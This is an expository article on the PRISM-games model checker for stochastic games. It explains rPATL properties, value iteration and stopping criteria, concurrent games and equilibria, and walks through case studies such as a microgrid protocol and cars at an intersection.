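# PRISM-games: verifying multi-agent systems as stochastic games

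## Games where players take turns, and the logic for stating guarantees

PRISM-games is a free program for analysing systems in which several decision-makers with different goals act under uncertainty. The user writes a mathematical model of the system and a precise property, for example that a vehicle reaches its destination with probability at least 0.9 whatever other road users do. The program then computes whether the property holds over every possible behaviour of the model, which is called model checking. If the property holds, the program can also produce a strategy (a rule for choosing actions) that achieves it, which is called strategy synthesis.

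Taolue Chen, Vojtěch Forejt, Marta Kwiatkowska, David Parker and Aistis Simaitis built the first version of PRISM-games in Kwiatkowska's group at the University of Oxford. Simaitis wrote his doctoral thesis there on the tool and its underlying logic. Parker kept working on the tool after moving to Birmingham, and Gethin Norman of Glasgow and Gabriel Santos of Oxford joined the project for the third version. Every version extends PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems first released in 2001.

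PRISM itself handles chance and at most one decision-maker, a combination called a Markov decision process. This is not enough when there is a second decision-maker and no statistics on how they behave. Suppose a car can take either of two roads. The first leads to its goal with probability 0.7. On the second it meets another driver, and it reaches its goal with probability 0.9 if the driver gives way and 0.6 if the driver pushes ahead. If an analyst knows that drivers give way half the time, they can treat the driver as part of chance, average the two numbers to 0.75, and send the car down the second road. PRISM can do that calculation. Without that statistic, the car's chance of success on the second road depends on what the driver wants. If the driver wants to stop the car, the probability there is 0.6, so the car does better on the first road, where it can guarantee 0.7. If the two cooperate,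 they can achieve 0.9 on the second road.

### States, players and strategies

*Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems* (Chen, Forejt and colleagues, 2012) sets out the formal model behind such examples. A turn-based stochastic game has a finite set of players and a finite set of states, and each state belongs to one player. The owner of the current state picks an available action, and the game moves to a next state drawn from a fixed probability distribution for that state and action. In the example, the car owns the start, the driver owns the meeting point on the second road, and two further states, goal and failure, end the journey.

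A strategy maps the history of play up to one of the player's own states to an action, or to probabilities for several actions. Many problems can be solved using far less than the whole history. A strategy is memoryless if it depends only on the current state, and deterministic if it always returns a single action. Once every player has a strategy, only chance remains, so each event has a definite probability. The model can also include rewards, which are non-negative numbers attached to states and often represent energy used or time elapsed.

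Users describe a model in a small programming language instead of listing its states by hand. *PRISM-games*, the 2013 tool paper by Chen, Forejt and colleagues, describes this language, in which each component of a system has variables and a list of commands. A command gives a condition, an optional action label, and the possible updates with their probabilities. The user assigns each action to a player, and early versions of the program reject any model in which two players could choose in the same state. Modellers often meet this restriction by making the players move in order. In *PRISM-games* (2017), Kwiatkowska, Parker and Wiltsche model three robots on a grid of six squares and add a scheduler that makes them move one after another. The second robot then knows where the first has gone, which real robots moving at the same time would not know.

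### Reading an rPATL formula

The 2012 paper also introduced rPATL (probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic with rewards), the language for stating properties. It takes a coalition operator from ATL, a logic for games without chance, and a probability operator from PCTL, a logic for probabilistic systems. Taolue Chen and J. Lu had combined the two logics in 2007 in a logic called PATL. Chen and colleagues added rewards and implemented the extended logic.

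For the car, the formula

⟨⟨car⟩⟩P≥0.7[F goal]

means that the car has a strategy under which, whatever the driver does, the probability of eventually reaching the goal is at least 0.7. The double brackets hold the coalition, the group of players whose ability is in question, and F stands for "eventually". The formula is true at the start of the game. Raise the threshold to 0.71 and it becomes false. The numerical form

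⟨⟨car,driver⟩⟩Pmax=?[F goal]

asks for the highest probability that the car and the driver can secure together, and the answer is 0.9.

The coalition must have a single strategy that works against every strategy of the other players. The program therefore treats the coalition as one player and everyone else as a second, and solves a zero-sum game between them, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In such a game, the driver has a strategy that holds the car below 0.7 exactly when the car cannot guarantee 0.7. But this game leaves out what the other players want. A driver who only wants to get home is treated as an opponent, so 0.7 is a safe figure but may be pessimistic, while 0.9 depends on the driver keeping to the joint plan. Equilibria, which were added to the tool later, give each side its own objective.

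Besides F, the logic has operators for "always" (G), "in the next state" (X), and "one condition holds until another does" (U), with or without a limit on the number of steps. Formulas can also be nested. Chen and colleagues used nesting in a study of sensors that must agree on the best of three targets. They started from a state in which every sensor preferred the worst target and asked how likely a coalition was to reach, within n steps, a state from which it could bring all sensors to the best target within 10 more steps with probability above 0.9. Larger coalitions recovered faster. When the target was instead a state from which the expected energy use stayed below 0.5 millijoules, a single sensor did better than any larger group. This may be partly because the energy count covers only members of the coalition. In the longer journal version, also titled *Automatic Verification of Competitive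 Stochastic Systems*, Chen, Forejt and colleagues add that the coalition is assumed to know which sensors are faulty, so the results are upper bounds on real performance.

A reward property must also specify what reward to assign to a path that never reaches its target. rPATL offers infinity, the total collected along the path, or zero. A one-player game in the appendix of the journal version shows how these options differ. In each round, the player collects 1 unit and then either banks the total, which reaches the target, or continues, with a 0.1 probability that the game ends before the total is banked.

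- If missing the target counts as infinite reward, a player who wants as much as possible never banks, and the value is infinite. This type suits costs to be minimised, such as the time an algorithm takes to finish.
- If the player keeps whatever has accumulated, carrying on for ever is again best and yields 10 units on average. Resource use is a natural application.
- If missing the target counts as zero, the player has to stop at some point. Banking in the ninth round gives 9 × 0.9⁸, about 3.87. No memoryless strategy gets above 25/9, about 2.78, because it cannot tell the ninth round from the first.

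So the zero type requires strategies with memory, and it is also what makes the full logic expensive to check.

### How the program finds the numbers

The main method is value iteration. The program gives the goal the value 1 and every other state the value 0, then repeatedly recomputes each state from its successors. For an action it takes the average of the successors' values, weighted by their probabilities. In a state of the coalition it keeps the largest of these averages, and in a state of the opponents the smallest. If s is a state, a an action and Δ(s,a)(s′) the probability of moving to s′, one sweep is

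new value of s = max or min over a of Σ Δ(s,a)(s′) × old value of s′.

The car's game settles almost at once.

| Sweep | Meeting point, driver opposed | Start, driver opposed | Meeting point, driver cooperating | Start, driver cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The value after sweep k is also the best probability of reaching the goal within k steps. With a cooperating driver, the start has value 0.7 after one sweep because the second road takes two moves. Recording which action gave the maximum in each state yields the strategy. When there is no step limit for reaching the goal, a memoryless, deterministic strategy is always enough.

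In games with loops, the values may approach their limit without reaching it. Chen and colleagues stop when no state's value has changed by more than a chosen threshold since the last sweep. In their experiments, each extra decimal place in the threshold took only a roughly constant number of further sweeps. This test is practical, but it does not bound the distance to the true value. For example, if a car reaches its goal with probability 0.001 on each attempt, crashes with probability 0.001, and otherwise tries again, its true chance of eventually reaching the goal is one half. A threshold of 0.01 would end the computation after the first sweep, with the answer 0.001.

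With a single player, a computer can find the best strategy in time polynomial in the size of the model. Chen and colleagues place the problem with two opposed players and no zero-type rewards in NP ∩ coNP, provided step limits are written in unary. Roughly, this means that both a "yes" and a "no" have a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. The certificate is a good strategy for one side, and fixing that strategy leaves only a one-player problem to solve. They wrote in 2013 that the existence of a polynomial-time algorithm was a long-standing open question. The full logic, with zero-type rewards, lies in the much larger class NEXP ∩ coNEXP, where the certificates can be exponentially long.

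### The microgrid study

The best-known early application was to a protocol for managing electricity demand in a microgrid, where neighbours share power from local sources such as wind and sun and need to avoid all drawing on it at once. Hildmann and Saffre proposed the protocol in 2011. At each time step, a manager contacts a random household, which may have a job to run. Running a job for one step costs as much as the number of jobs then running, so the total bill grows with the square of the load. If the cost is below an agreed limit, the household starts its job. If not, it starts the job with an agreed probability and otherwise gives it up. In simulations, the protocol lowered peaks and costs, provided every household obeyed it.

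Chen and colleagues dropped the proviso. They made each household a player, covered three days of 16 steps each, let jobs last up to four steps, and set the cost limit at 1.5. In the code that accompanies PRISM's *Microgrid Demand Side Management*, this limit means a household may start a job freely only when nothing else is running. They then let groups of households ignore the limit and computed the expected value per member that each group could guarantee, measuring value as jobs run per unit of cost.

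| Households | States | Transitions | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 743,904 | 2,145,120 | 62 seconds |
| 6 | 2,384,369 | 7,260,756 | 222 seconds |
| 7 | 6,241,312 | 19,678,246 | 1,055 seconds |

A household that ignored the limit, alone or in a small group, could guarantee itself more than households got from any larger collaboration. The researchers published the size of the gain as a graph, without giving numbers. Parker (2012) called it a "strong incentive to deviate" in *Automated Game-theoretic Verification for Probabilistic Systems*. Simulation had not revealed the weakness because every simulated household obeyed the limit.

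Their repair lets the manager cancel one job per step whenever the cost is above the limit. Full collaboration then becomes the best option, and small groups of defectors can no longer guarantee themselves more. In the published code, the manager is a player outside every coalition of households and can cancel any running job or none, so the query for a lone defector computes what it can guarantee itself when cancellations hurt it as much as possible. A manager who cancelled at random would punish less, and the analysis does not show that this would still leave a defector no better off. The analysis was limited to seven households because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of households.

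### Several objectives, and systems built from parts

Each query so far concerns a single quantity, but a real controller usually has to balance several. Version 2.0 added support for Boolean combinations of reward objectives. For instance, a coalition can aim to keep energy use within a limit and finish at least a given number of tasks, whatever the other players do.

Suppose the first road uses 2 litres of fuel and the second uses 1 litre. Against a hostile driver, the car can have a 0.7 chance of arrival for 2 litres or a 0.6 chance for 1 litre. If the car must have at least a 0.65 chance of arrival and use at most 1.5 litres on average, neither road meets both requirements, but choosing between them with a fair coin does. Randomising is therefore necessary here, though it had no benefit when arrival was the only objective. The outcomes of the two roads and of all the mixtures between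 them form the Pareto curve, on which no objective can improve without another getting worse.

The program computes these curves with a version of value iteration that stores a set of achievable combinations for each state, as a polytope (a many-dimensional polygon). Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that the averaging step takes the most computation, because combining two sets can multiply the number of corners. The method handles total-reward objectives only in games where play ends with probability 1 whatever the players do. For long-run averages, the restriction is instead on who controls the part of the game where play finally settles.

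The urban driving study shows how long synthesis can take. A car chooses its roads through a village, while an adversary controls hazards such as pedestrians, obstacles and traffic jams, with probabilities drawn from statistics about each road. The car has three objectives: to reach its destination, to avoid accidents and to use good roads. The Charlton model had only 501 states and the Islip model 1,527, yet synthesis took 2,603 and 1,968 seconds respectively. The seven-household microgrid model, with over six million states but only one objective, took less than half as long as the Charlton model on the same kind of machine. The resulting driving strategy has a known trade-off between the objectives against the worst hazards the model permits. How well it works on an actual road depends on how well the statistics describe that road.

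Version 2.0 also let users analyse a large system in pieces, through assume-guarantee synthesis. Suppose one component has a strategy that achieves a goal G as long as its surroundings satisfy an assumption A, and a second component has a strategy that ensures A. Then the two strategies together achieve G, and users don't have to build the combined game. The method requires the opponent to meet a fairness condition. Every trade-off it finds is achievable in the whole system, but it may miss some that a direct analysis would find. In a study of aircraft power supply, analysing two components of 7,296 states each took 586 and 484 seconds. A joint model could have had up to 53 million states, far more than the roughly six million the program handled elsewhere.

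### Releases

PRISM's news page announced the first release in February 2012, but the tool paper came out at a conference in March 2013, and the release is often dated to that year. Version 2.0 followed in October 2015, though it is sometimes dated 2016. Version 2.1, in May 2019, was mostly maintenance, and according to PRISM's changelog it moved some of the compositional functions into a separate branch "for now". Version 3.0 came out as a beta in January 2020 and in full that May. *PRISM-games 3.0*, the paper on that release by Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, presents games with simultaneous moves.

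In November 2023, version 3.2 added symbolic model checking for turn-based games. This technique stores sets of states in compressed form instead of listing them one by one. Version 3.2.1 followed on 11 January 2024. The news page announced 3.2.2, with support for a new file format, in January 2026, but PRISM's download page for the games tool still listed 3.2.1 as current in June 2026. The parent program, PRISM, has moved faster, reaching version 4.11 on 9 October 2026.

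## Games where players move at the same time

Early versions of PRISM-games could not model robots that move at the same time, which is why the three robots on the grid had to take turns. Concurrent stochastic games remove this limit. In each state, every player picks an available action, or idles if they have none, without seeing the others' choices. The state and the combination of actions determine the probability of each possible next state. Players still know everything that happened in earlier rounds. A turn-based game is the special case in which at most one player has a real choice in each state.

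The game hide-or-run shows how a turn-based model misrepresents simultaneous moves. *Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007) adapted it from earlier work. Player 1 is behind a small hill and wants to get home without being hit by player 2, who has a single snowball. In each round, player 1 hides or runs while player 2 throws or waits.

| | Player 2 throws | Player 2 waits |
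|---|---|---|
| Player 1 hides | player 1 wins | another round |
| Player 1 runs | player 1 loses | player 1 wins |

Hiding from a throw counts as a win because player 2 has no more snowballs and player 1 can walk home.

A turn-based model must have one player move first, and in this game the order determines the value. If player 1 moves first and player 2 sees the move, player 2 throws when player 1 runs and waits when player 1 hides. Player 1 cannot guarantee any chance of winning, so the value is 0. If player 2 moves first, player 1 hides when player 2 throws and runs when player 2 waits, so the value is 1.

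When both players choose at once, player 1 has to be unpredictable. Suppose player 1 runs with a small probability e in every round. Whenever player 2 throws, the chance that player 1 is running is e. If player 2 never throws, player 1 eventually runs and gets home. This strategy therefore guarantees a win with probability at least 1 − e. No strategy guarantees a win with probability 1, because player 2 can wait forever if player 1 never runs, and if player 1 runs with positive probability in some round, player 2 can throw in the first such round. The value is therefore 1, but only as a limit. Against an opponent who never throws, a strategy of this kind that guarantees 0.999 takes a thousand rounds on average.

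De Alfaro and colleagues call this limit-sure winning, and distinguish it from almost-sure winning, where a single strategy achieves probability 1. In their example of almost-sure winning, a player throws a snowball at one of two windows in each round while the opponent stands behind one of them. An opponent who knows the sequence of throws can dodge forever, but if the player picks the window by tossing a coin, each throw hits with probability 1/2, so the player eventually hits with probability 1. Their algorithms find the states from which a player can win in either sense, in time quadratic in the size of the game.

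### Solving a table in every state

To compute values in general, the program again uses value iteration, but it can no longer just take a maximum or a minimum in each state. It has to solve a one-shot game. For a state s, it builds a table with a row for each action a of the coalition and a column for each action b of the opponents. The entry is the average value of the successors:

z(a,b) = Σ Δ(s,a,b)(s′) × old value of s′.

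The coalition wants probabilities x(a) for its actions that give the best average payoff in the worst column. They are the solution of a linear program, a type of optimisation problem for which fast standard software exists:

maximise w subject to

- Σₐ x(a) z(a,b) ≥ w for every column b,
- x(a) ≥ 0 for every row a, and Σₐ x(a) = 1.

The best w becomes the new value of s. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the opponents can also choose probabilities that keep the coalition from getting more than this w, and a companion linear program finds them.

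In hide-or-run, let v be the value of another round from the previous iteration, and let x be the probability that player 1 runs. Player 1 gets 1 − x if player 2 throws and (1 − x)v + x if player 2 waits. As x grows, the first amount falls and the second rises, so player 1 does best by making them equal. This gives x = (1 − v)/(2 − v) and a new value of 1/(2 − v). Starting from 0, the successive values are as follows.

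| Sweep | Value | Probability of running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| n | n/(n+1) | 1/(n+1) |

As in turn-based games, the value after n sweeps is what player 1 can guarantee within n rounds. In the table, with three rounds left, player 1 runs with probability 1/4, then 1/3, then 1/2. This is equivalent to choosing with equal probability among four plans: run in round one, two or three, or never. Whatever player 2 does, exactly one of the four plans loses.

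In 2018, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues added this method to PRISM-games and adapted rPATL to concurrent games in *Automated Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*. Recording x in every state yields a strategy. For a property without a step limit, the strategy needs no memory, but it usually has to randomise and may achieve slightly less than the value. To decide whether a formula holds, they compare the value with the threshold. In hide-or-run, this gives the right answer for every threshold below 1. At a threshold of exactly 1, the comparison succeeds even though no strategy achieves the property with probability 1.

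### Knowing when to stop

Sweep n of the example raises the value by 1/(n(n+1)) but leaves an error of 1/(n+1), which shrinks much more slowly. If the program stops once a sweep changes the value by less than 10⁻⁶, it will run 1,000 sweeps and return 1000/1001. The error is then about 10⁻³, a thousand times the threshold. Reducing it to 10⁻⁶ would take about a million sweeps.

PRISM-games uses a test of this sort, based on the relative change. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* that it does not guarantee accuracy. Because the values rise from below, player 1 can guarantee the 0.999. But player 2's chance of keeping player 1 from home for ever is calculated as the remainder, about 0.001, when the true value is 0. So for properties about staying safe, the same error makes the guarantee look better than it is.

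In much worse cases, the number of sweeps grows doubly exponentially with the number of states, as Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen (2010) proved in *The complexity of solving reachability games using value and strategy iteration*. They ran strategy iteration, a related method that never needs more rounds than value iteration, on a game with seven positions, two actions per player and a value of 1. After 100 million rounds, the computed value was 0.248. It rose only from 0.134 to 0.165 between rounds 10,000 and 100,000, so a test that stops when that position's value changes by less than 10⁻⁶ in a round would have stopped by then with an answer below 0.17. A strategy that wins this game with probability above 0.9 needs probabilities written to roughly 64 decimal places.

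Both of these games have a value of exactly 1, and PRISM-games can find states with this value before it starts iterating, using algorithms of the kind de Alfaro and colleagues developed. But this check doesn't help if hide-or-run is changed slightly, so that player 1 arrives home to find the door locked half the time and loses if it is. Every value in the table of sweeps then halves, while the probabilities of running stay the same. The true value is 1/2, and the sweeps converge as slowly as before.

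A sound test needs an upper bound that decreases to the same limit as the rising values. Starting from 1 instead of 0 and applying the same update does not always give one, as Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger (2025) show in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games*. Their example is a version of hide-or-run with slippery ground. If player 1 runs while player 2 waits, player 1 gets home, falls and gets wet, or stays put, each with probability 1/3. The update becomes (1 + v)/(4 − 2v). Starting from 0, it gives 0.25, then 0.36, and tends to the true value of 0.5. Starting from 1, it always gives 1, because hiding then appears to be worth 1 whatever player 2 does, even though a player who always hides may never get home.

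Grobelna and colleagues' algorithm looks for sets of states in which the two players could together keep the game going for ever. Within each set, it lowers the upper bound to what player 1 can get from strategies that leave the set. The researchers prove that the upper and lower bounds then converge, so the program can stop once the gap is smaller than the error the user will accept. One earlier attempt produced upper bounds below the true value. Another, the rule in *Stopping Criteria for Value and Strategy Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability Games* (Eisentraut, Křetínský and Rotar, 2019), does not always converge when a game contains such sets.

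The 2025 result settles whether a sound stopping rule for value iteration exists, but solving a game can still take doubly exponential time in the worst case, and Grobelna and colleagues left implementing the method in PRISM-games for later. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026) proves that deciding whether the value lies above or below a threshold by a given margin is in NP ∩ coNP, the class that also contains the turn-based problem. This was hard to prove because near-optimal strategies can involve probabilities so small that writing them out takes exponential space. The proof shows that short certificates exist but does not give a fast way to find them.

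### Coalitions that share a coin

Treating a coalition as one player now also means assuming that its members can coordinate their random choices. *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter with an example in which two robots push an object towards a sliding door. Each robot pushes to the left or to the right, while an opponent decides which side is open. The robots succeed if both push towards the open side, and try again if both push towards the closed side. If they push in different directions, the object breaks.

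If the robots share a coin that the opponent cannot see, they always push the same way, get through with probability 1/2 each round, and eventually succeed with probability 1. If each tosses its own coin, a round ends in success with probability 1/4, in another try with probability 1/4 and in breakage with probability 1/2. Their overall chance of success is then 1/3, and Brice and colleagues show that no other pair of independent strategies guarantees more. PRISM-games would return 1, which is correct if the robots have a single controller or a private channel between them, but far too high if they have neither. Brice and colleagues built a separate solver for independent randomisation. It solves a harder problem, but its running times on their benchmarks are comparable to those of PRISM-games.

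### What version 3.0 added

Algorithms for concurrent stochastic games had existed for years, but nobody had built them into a tool and applied them to realistic models. GIST supported chance only in turn-based games. GAVS+ allowed simultaneous moves only in games without chance, as did PRALINE and EAGLE, which computed equilibria.

The modelling language had to change too. In the 2018 prototype, only one player could update each variable, and the update could not depend on what the others chose. That rules out something as ordinary as two radio users interfering with each other. In the version 3.0 paper, Kwiatkowska and colleagues model this case with commands that carry a list of actions, one for each player involved:

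`[t1,t2] true -> q2:(c'=false) + (1-q2):(c'=true);`

This line applies when both users transmit at once, and sets the probability of a collision to 1 − q2. Separate lines cover the cases in which only one of them transmits. Each user's part of the model can read the new value of c in the same step to determine whether the message got through. Rewards can also depend on joint actions, for example to count how often both users transmit together. Players now control whole components of the model, and a component that makes no choices, such as the radio channel, need not be assigned to a player. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) has since extended the tool to concurrent games in which only a range is known for each probability.

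Version 3.0 also introduced games with real-time clocks, though only turn-based ones. The program translates them automatically into ordinary turn-based games and solves those.

### Investors against the market

Kwiatkowska and colleagues took an existing turn-based model of futures trading with a single investor and made the investor and the market decide simultaneously. Each month, the investor may invest, the market may bar the investor from doing so, and share values then change at random. Deciding simultaneously did not help the investor, because both sides have the same information and the market can work out when investing is best without seeing the investor's decision.

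They then added a second investor, with lower profits for both if they cash in during the same month. In the turn-based version, the market picks the order in which the investors decide, then moves last. Over three months, the first investor can guarantee a profit of at most 3.75 against the market and the rival together, by investing in the first month, when the market cannot intervene. With simultaneous decisions, the first investor can guarantee about 4.33, or 15% more. To achieve this, the investor invests in the first month with probability 0.495. In the second month, it invests for certain if the rival has cashed in, and otherwise with probability 0.965 if shares rose and 0.954 if they fell. Any investor still waiting invests in the third and last month.

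The first investor gains from simultaneous moves because a rival who cannot see its decision cannot be sure of investing in the same month to spoil the profit. If the rival cooperates, the first investor's profit is the same in both models. When the investors maximise their joint profit, simultaneous moves help again, because the market knows when one of them should invest but not which one will.

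Modelling a system as turn-based can also hide a weakness. In one example, providers in a network share information about customers who fail to pay. A user who can approach several providers at once gets more unpaid services than in the turn-based model, because the providers have no time to warn each other.

That network is also the largest concurrent model in the version 3.0 paper's tests of zero-sum properties.

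| Model | States | Transitions | Time to build | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-centric network | 2,993,308 | 11,392,196 | 199 s | 1,061 s |
| Futures market | 1,398,441 | 7,374,616 | 51 s | 1,030 s |
| Aloha communication protocol | 556,168 | 2,401,113 | 16 s | 318 s |
| Two robots on a 10-by-10 grid | 159,202 | 10,765,010 | 31 s | 115 s |

An Aloha model about six times as large, with 3,334,681 states, took 3,129 seconds to check for an equilibrium property. The seven-household microgrid, a turn-based game with twice as many states, took about as long on a different machine. For concurrent games, the program spends most of its time solving a table for every state in every sweep, so adding actions slows it down more than in turn-based games.

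## Nash and correlated equilibria

A zero-sum property can understate what a player can achieve when the others have no reason to oppose it, as with the driver who only wants to get home. Suppose two radio users share a channel for two time slots. Each has one packet to send and enough energy to transmit once, and if both transmit in the same slot, neither packet gets through. If user 2 only wanted to block user 1, it would pick a slot at random, and the highest probability of success that user 1 could guarantee would be 1/2. But blocking user 1 also loses user 2's own packet. If user 2 wants that packet to arrive, the two can take one slot each, and both succeed with certainty.

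In *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2018) discuss a version of this example in which each side has its own objective. In all their case studies, at least one player did better than with strategies computed for the zero-sum version, and in almost all, neither player did worse.

### Equilibria and how to choose among them

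A Nash equilibrium is a strategy for each player such that no player can get more by changing only its own strategy. There are two Nash equilibria in which the users take one slot each, depending on who goes first. In a third, each user picks a slot at random and succeeds only half the time. So a game can have several equilibria, and some may be bad for everyone.

In games with many states, PRISM-games looks for subgame-perfect equilibria, which are Nash equilibria from every state, including states that play never reaches if everyone follows their strategy. This rules out equilibria that rely on empty threats, such as a driver threatening to ram anyone who enters a junction when ramming would hurt that driver more than giving way.

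If players randomise in a Nash equilibrium, they do so independently. A correlated equilibrium adds a shared random signal that recommends an action to each player. Players know the probabilities but see only their own recommendation, and no player can gain by ignoring it while the others follow theirs. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. The shared signal lets the radio users decide who goes first with a single coin toss.

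In *Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022) added correlated equilibria to the tool, along with a second rule for choosing among equilibria. The original rule, social welfare, picks an equilibrium with the largest sum of the players' values, or the smallest sum if the values are costs. The new rule, social fairness, picks one with the smallest gap between the highest and lowest values.

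### Three cars at an intersection

The 2022 paper illustrates the differences with three cars that meet at an intersection. Car 2's path crosses the other two cars' paths, which do not cross each other. Each car either goes or yields.

| Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 | Payoffs (car 1, car 2, car 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| goes | goes | goes | −1000, −1000, −100 |
| goes | goes | yields | −1000, −100, −5 |
| goes | yields | goes | 5, −5, 5 |
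| goes | yields | yields | 5, −5, −5 |
| yields | goes | goes | −5, −1000, −100 |
| yields | goes | yields | −5, 5, −5 |
| yields | yields | goes | −5, −5, 5 |
| yields | yields | yields | −10, −10, −10 |

This game has three Nash equilibria. In the first, car 2 yields and the others go. In the second, car 2 goes and the others yield. In the third, car 1 always yields, car 2 yields with probability 0.864, and car 3 yields with probability 0.985. The selection rules give the following results.

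| Rule | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 | Sum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare, Nash or correlated | 5 | −5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Fair Nash | −9.25 | −9.93 | −9.32 | −28.50 | 0.67 |
| Fair correlated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fair Nash equilibrium is fair only because every car does badly. About 85% of the time, all three cars yield and none of them moves. Each car would do better in either of the other two equilibria, where no car gets less than −5. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention, but do not adopt, a rule that would exclude the fair equilibrium by choosing the one whose worst-off player does best.

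In the fair correlated equilibrium, a coin toss decides whether car 2 goes or cars 1 and 3 go. Here each car can work out from its own signal what the others will do, so it is easy to check that none gains by disobeying.

| Car | Signal | Payoff if it obeys | Payoff if it disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | go | 5 | −5 |
| 1 | yield | −5 | −1000 |
| 2 | go | 5 | −10 |
| 2 | yield | −5 | −1000 |
| 3 | go | 5 | −5 |
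| 3 | yield | −5 | −100 |

This coin is not the only correlated equilibrium that satisfies the fairness rule. Suppose a signal tells all three cars to yield with probability 1/2 and otherwise uses the same coin. This is also a correlated equilibrium with a gap of 0, but every car gets −5. To get the better of the two, a user has to ask for a large sum as a second criterion.

The 2022 paper also considers a reckless second driver, whose payoff when all three cars go is −4.5 instead of −1000. It reports that the fair correlated equilibrium does not change, but this cannot be exactly right. When the coin tells car 2 to yield, car 2 knows that the others are going, so it gets −4.5 by going and −5 by yielding. A small change to the signal restores the equilibrium. If the signal sends car 1 alone at least once for every 190 times it sends cars 1 and 3 together, and car 2 cannot see car 3's signal,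 then car 2 can no longer be sure that all three would go, and the risk of losing 100 is enough to make it yield.

### Solving for an equilibrium in each state

To find equilibria, the program still uses value iteration but changes the one-shot game it solves in each state. Each cell of the game's payoff table now holds one number per coalition, and the program looks for an equilibrium of the game.

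For two coalitions, PRISM-games finds Nash equilibria using labelled polytopes. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when every action of each player is either unused or a best response to the other player's strategy. Each condition holds in a polytope (a region with flat sides), so the whole requirement is a logical combination of linear inequalities. A constraint solver finds one solution. The program then excludes that solution's support (the actions each player uses with positive probability) and searches for another, repeating until none is left.

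The program then keeps the equilibrium with the best sum. If several tie, Kwiatkowska and colleagues choose the one that is best for player 1, so the order in which a user lists the players can determine who benefits.

With three or more coalitions, a player's expected payoff depends on products of the others' probabilities, so the inequalities are no longer linear. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) goes through the supports one at a time. For each support, a nonlinear optimiser searches for the probabilities that give the largest sum of values, while ensuring that all the actions a player uses give that player the same value and that no unused action gives more. If player i has kᵢ actions, the number of supports is the product of the terms 2^kᵢ − 1, so three players with four actions each have 15³ = 3,375 supports.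 The tool does not compute fair Nash equilibria for more than two players.

Having more than two coalitions also complicates what happens when one reaches its goal before the others. With two, the program lets the finished coalition help the other, which doesn't affect its own value. With three, the finished coalition could help one of the remaining two against the other, so the program keeps it in the game with its value fixed.

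Correlated equilibria are simpler. The unknowns are the probabilities p(a) of each combination of actions a, and the program solves a single linear program:

maximise Σₐ p(a) × (u₁(a) + … + uₙ(a)) subject to

- Σ p(a) × (uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(a with b replaced by c)) ≥ 0 for every player i and every two different actions b and c of that player, where the sum runs over the combinations in which player i plays b,
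- p(a) ≥ 0 for every a, and Σₐ p(a) = 1.

Here uᵢ(a) is player i's payoff. The first constraint means that a player told to play b cannot gain on average by playing c. The intersection has eight unknowns and six constraints of this kind, one for each row of the table of signals.

For the fair version, Kwiatkowska and colleagues minimise the gap between the players' highest and lowest values. They define these two values with if-then conditions, which a linear solver does not accept, so they use a slower, more general solver. They could instead add two unknowns, m and M, require every player's value to lie between them, and minimise M − m. This is again a linear program.

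### Writing the property

The extended version of rPATL lists the coalitions, the type of equilibrium, the selection rule and one objective per coalition. For example,

⟨⟨car1:car2⟩⟩(NE,SW)max≥1.8(P[¬crash U goal1] + P[¬crash U goal2])

means that, in a welfare-optimal subgame-perfect Nash equilibrium, the two cars' probabilities of reaching their goals without a crash add up to at least 1.8. Users can write CE for correlated equilibria, SF for social fairness and min for costs, and "=?" instead of a threshold returns the sum. The threshold applies only to the sum, so 1.8 could mean 0.9 for each car, or 1 for one and 0.8 for the other. A threshold of 2 would require both cars to succeed with certainty.

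For objectives without a time limit, the method assumes that, whatever the players do, play reaches with probability 1 a point where each objective has either succeeded or failed. For a reward collected until a target is reached, play must reach the target with probability 1. Without this assumption, the values can oscillate forever. The assumption excludes a game in which two radio users can both wait indefinitely. Kwiatkowska and colleagues changed some of their models to satisfy it, though they say it did not limit the method's use in their case studies.

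Even then, for objectives with no time limit, the program looks only for approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing its strategy. These exist for every ε above 0, but in 2020 the researchers described the existence of exact equilibria for such objectives as an open problem. Hide-or-run, which the assumption excludes, has no exact equilibrium, because one would have to include a strategy for player 1 that wins with probability 1, and no such strategy exists.

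The researchers prove that enough sweeps produce an approximate equilibrium for any chosen ε. However, the program's usual stopping test, here applied to the sum of the values, cannot determine whether enough sweeps have been done. In the case studies of the first equilibrium paper, all the computed strategies were exact equilibria. For objectives with a time limit, the program works backwards from the last step, and the computation is exact.

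### Choosing the best equilibrium in every state

The program picks the best equilibrium of each state's table, so players can never threaten to switch to a worse one. This can be a disadvantage, as in a two-round game where each player shares or takes in the first round.

| | Player 2 shares | Player 2 takes |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 shares | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 takes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the second round, each player chooses A or B. They get 3 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ.

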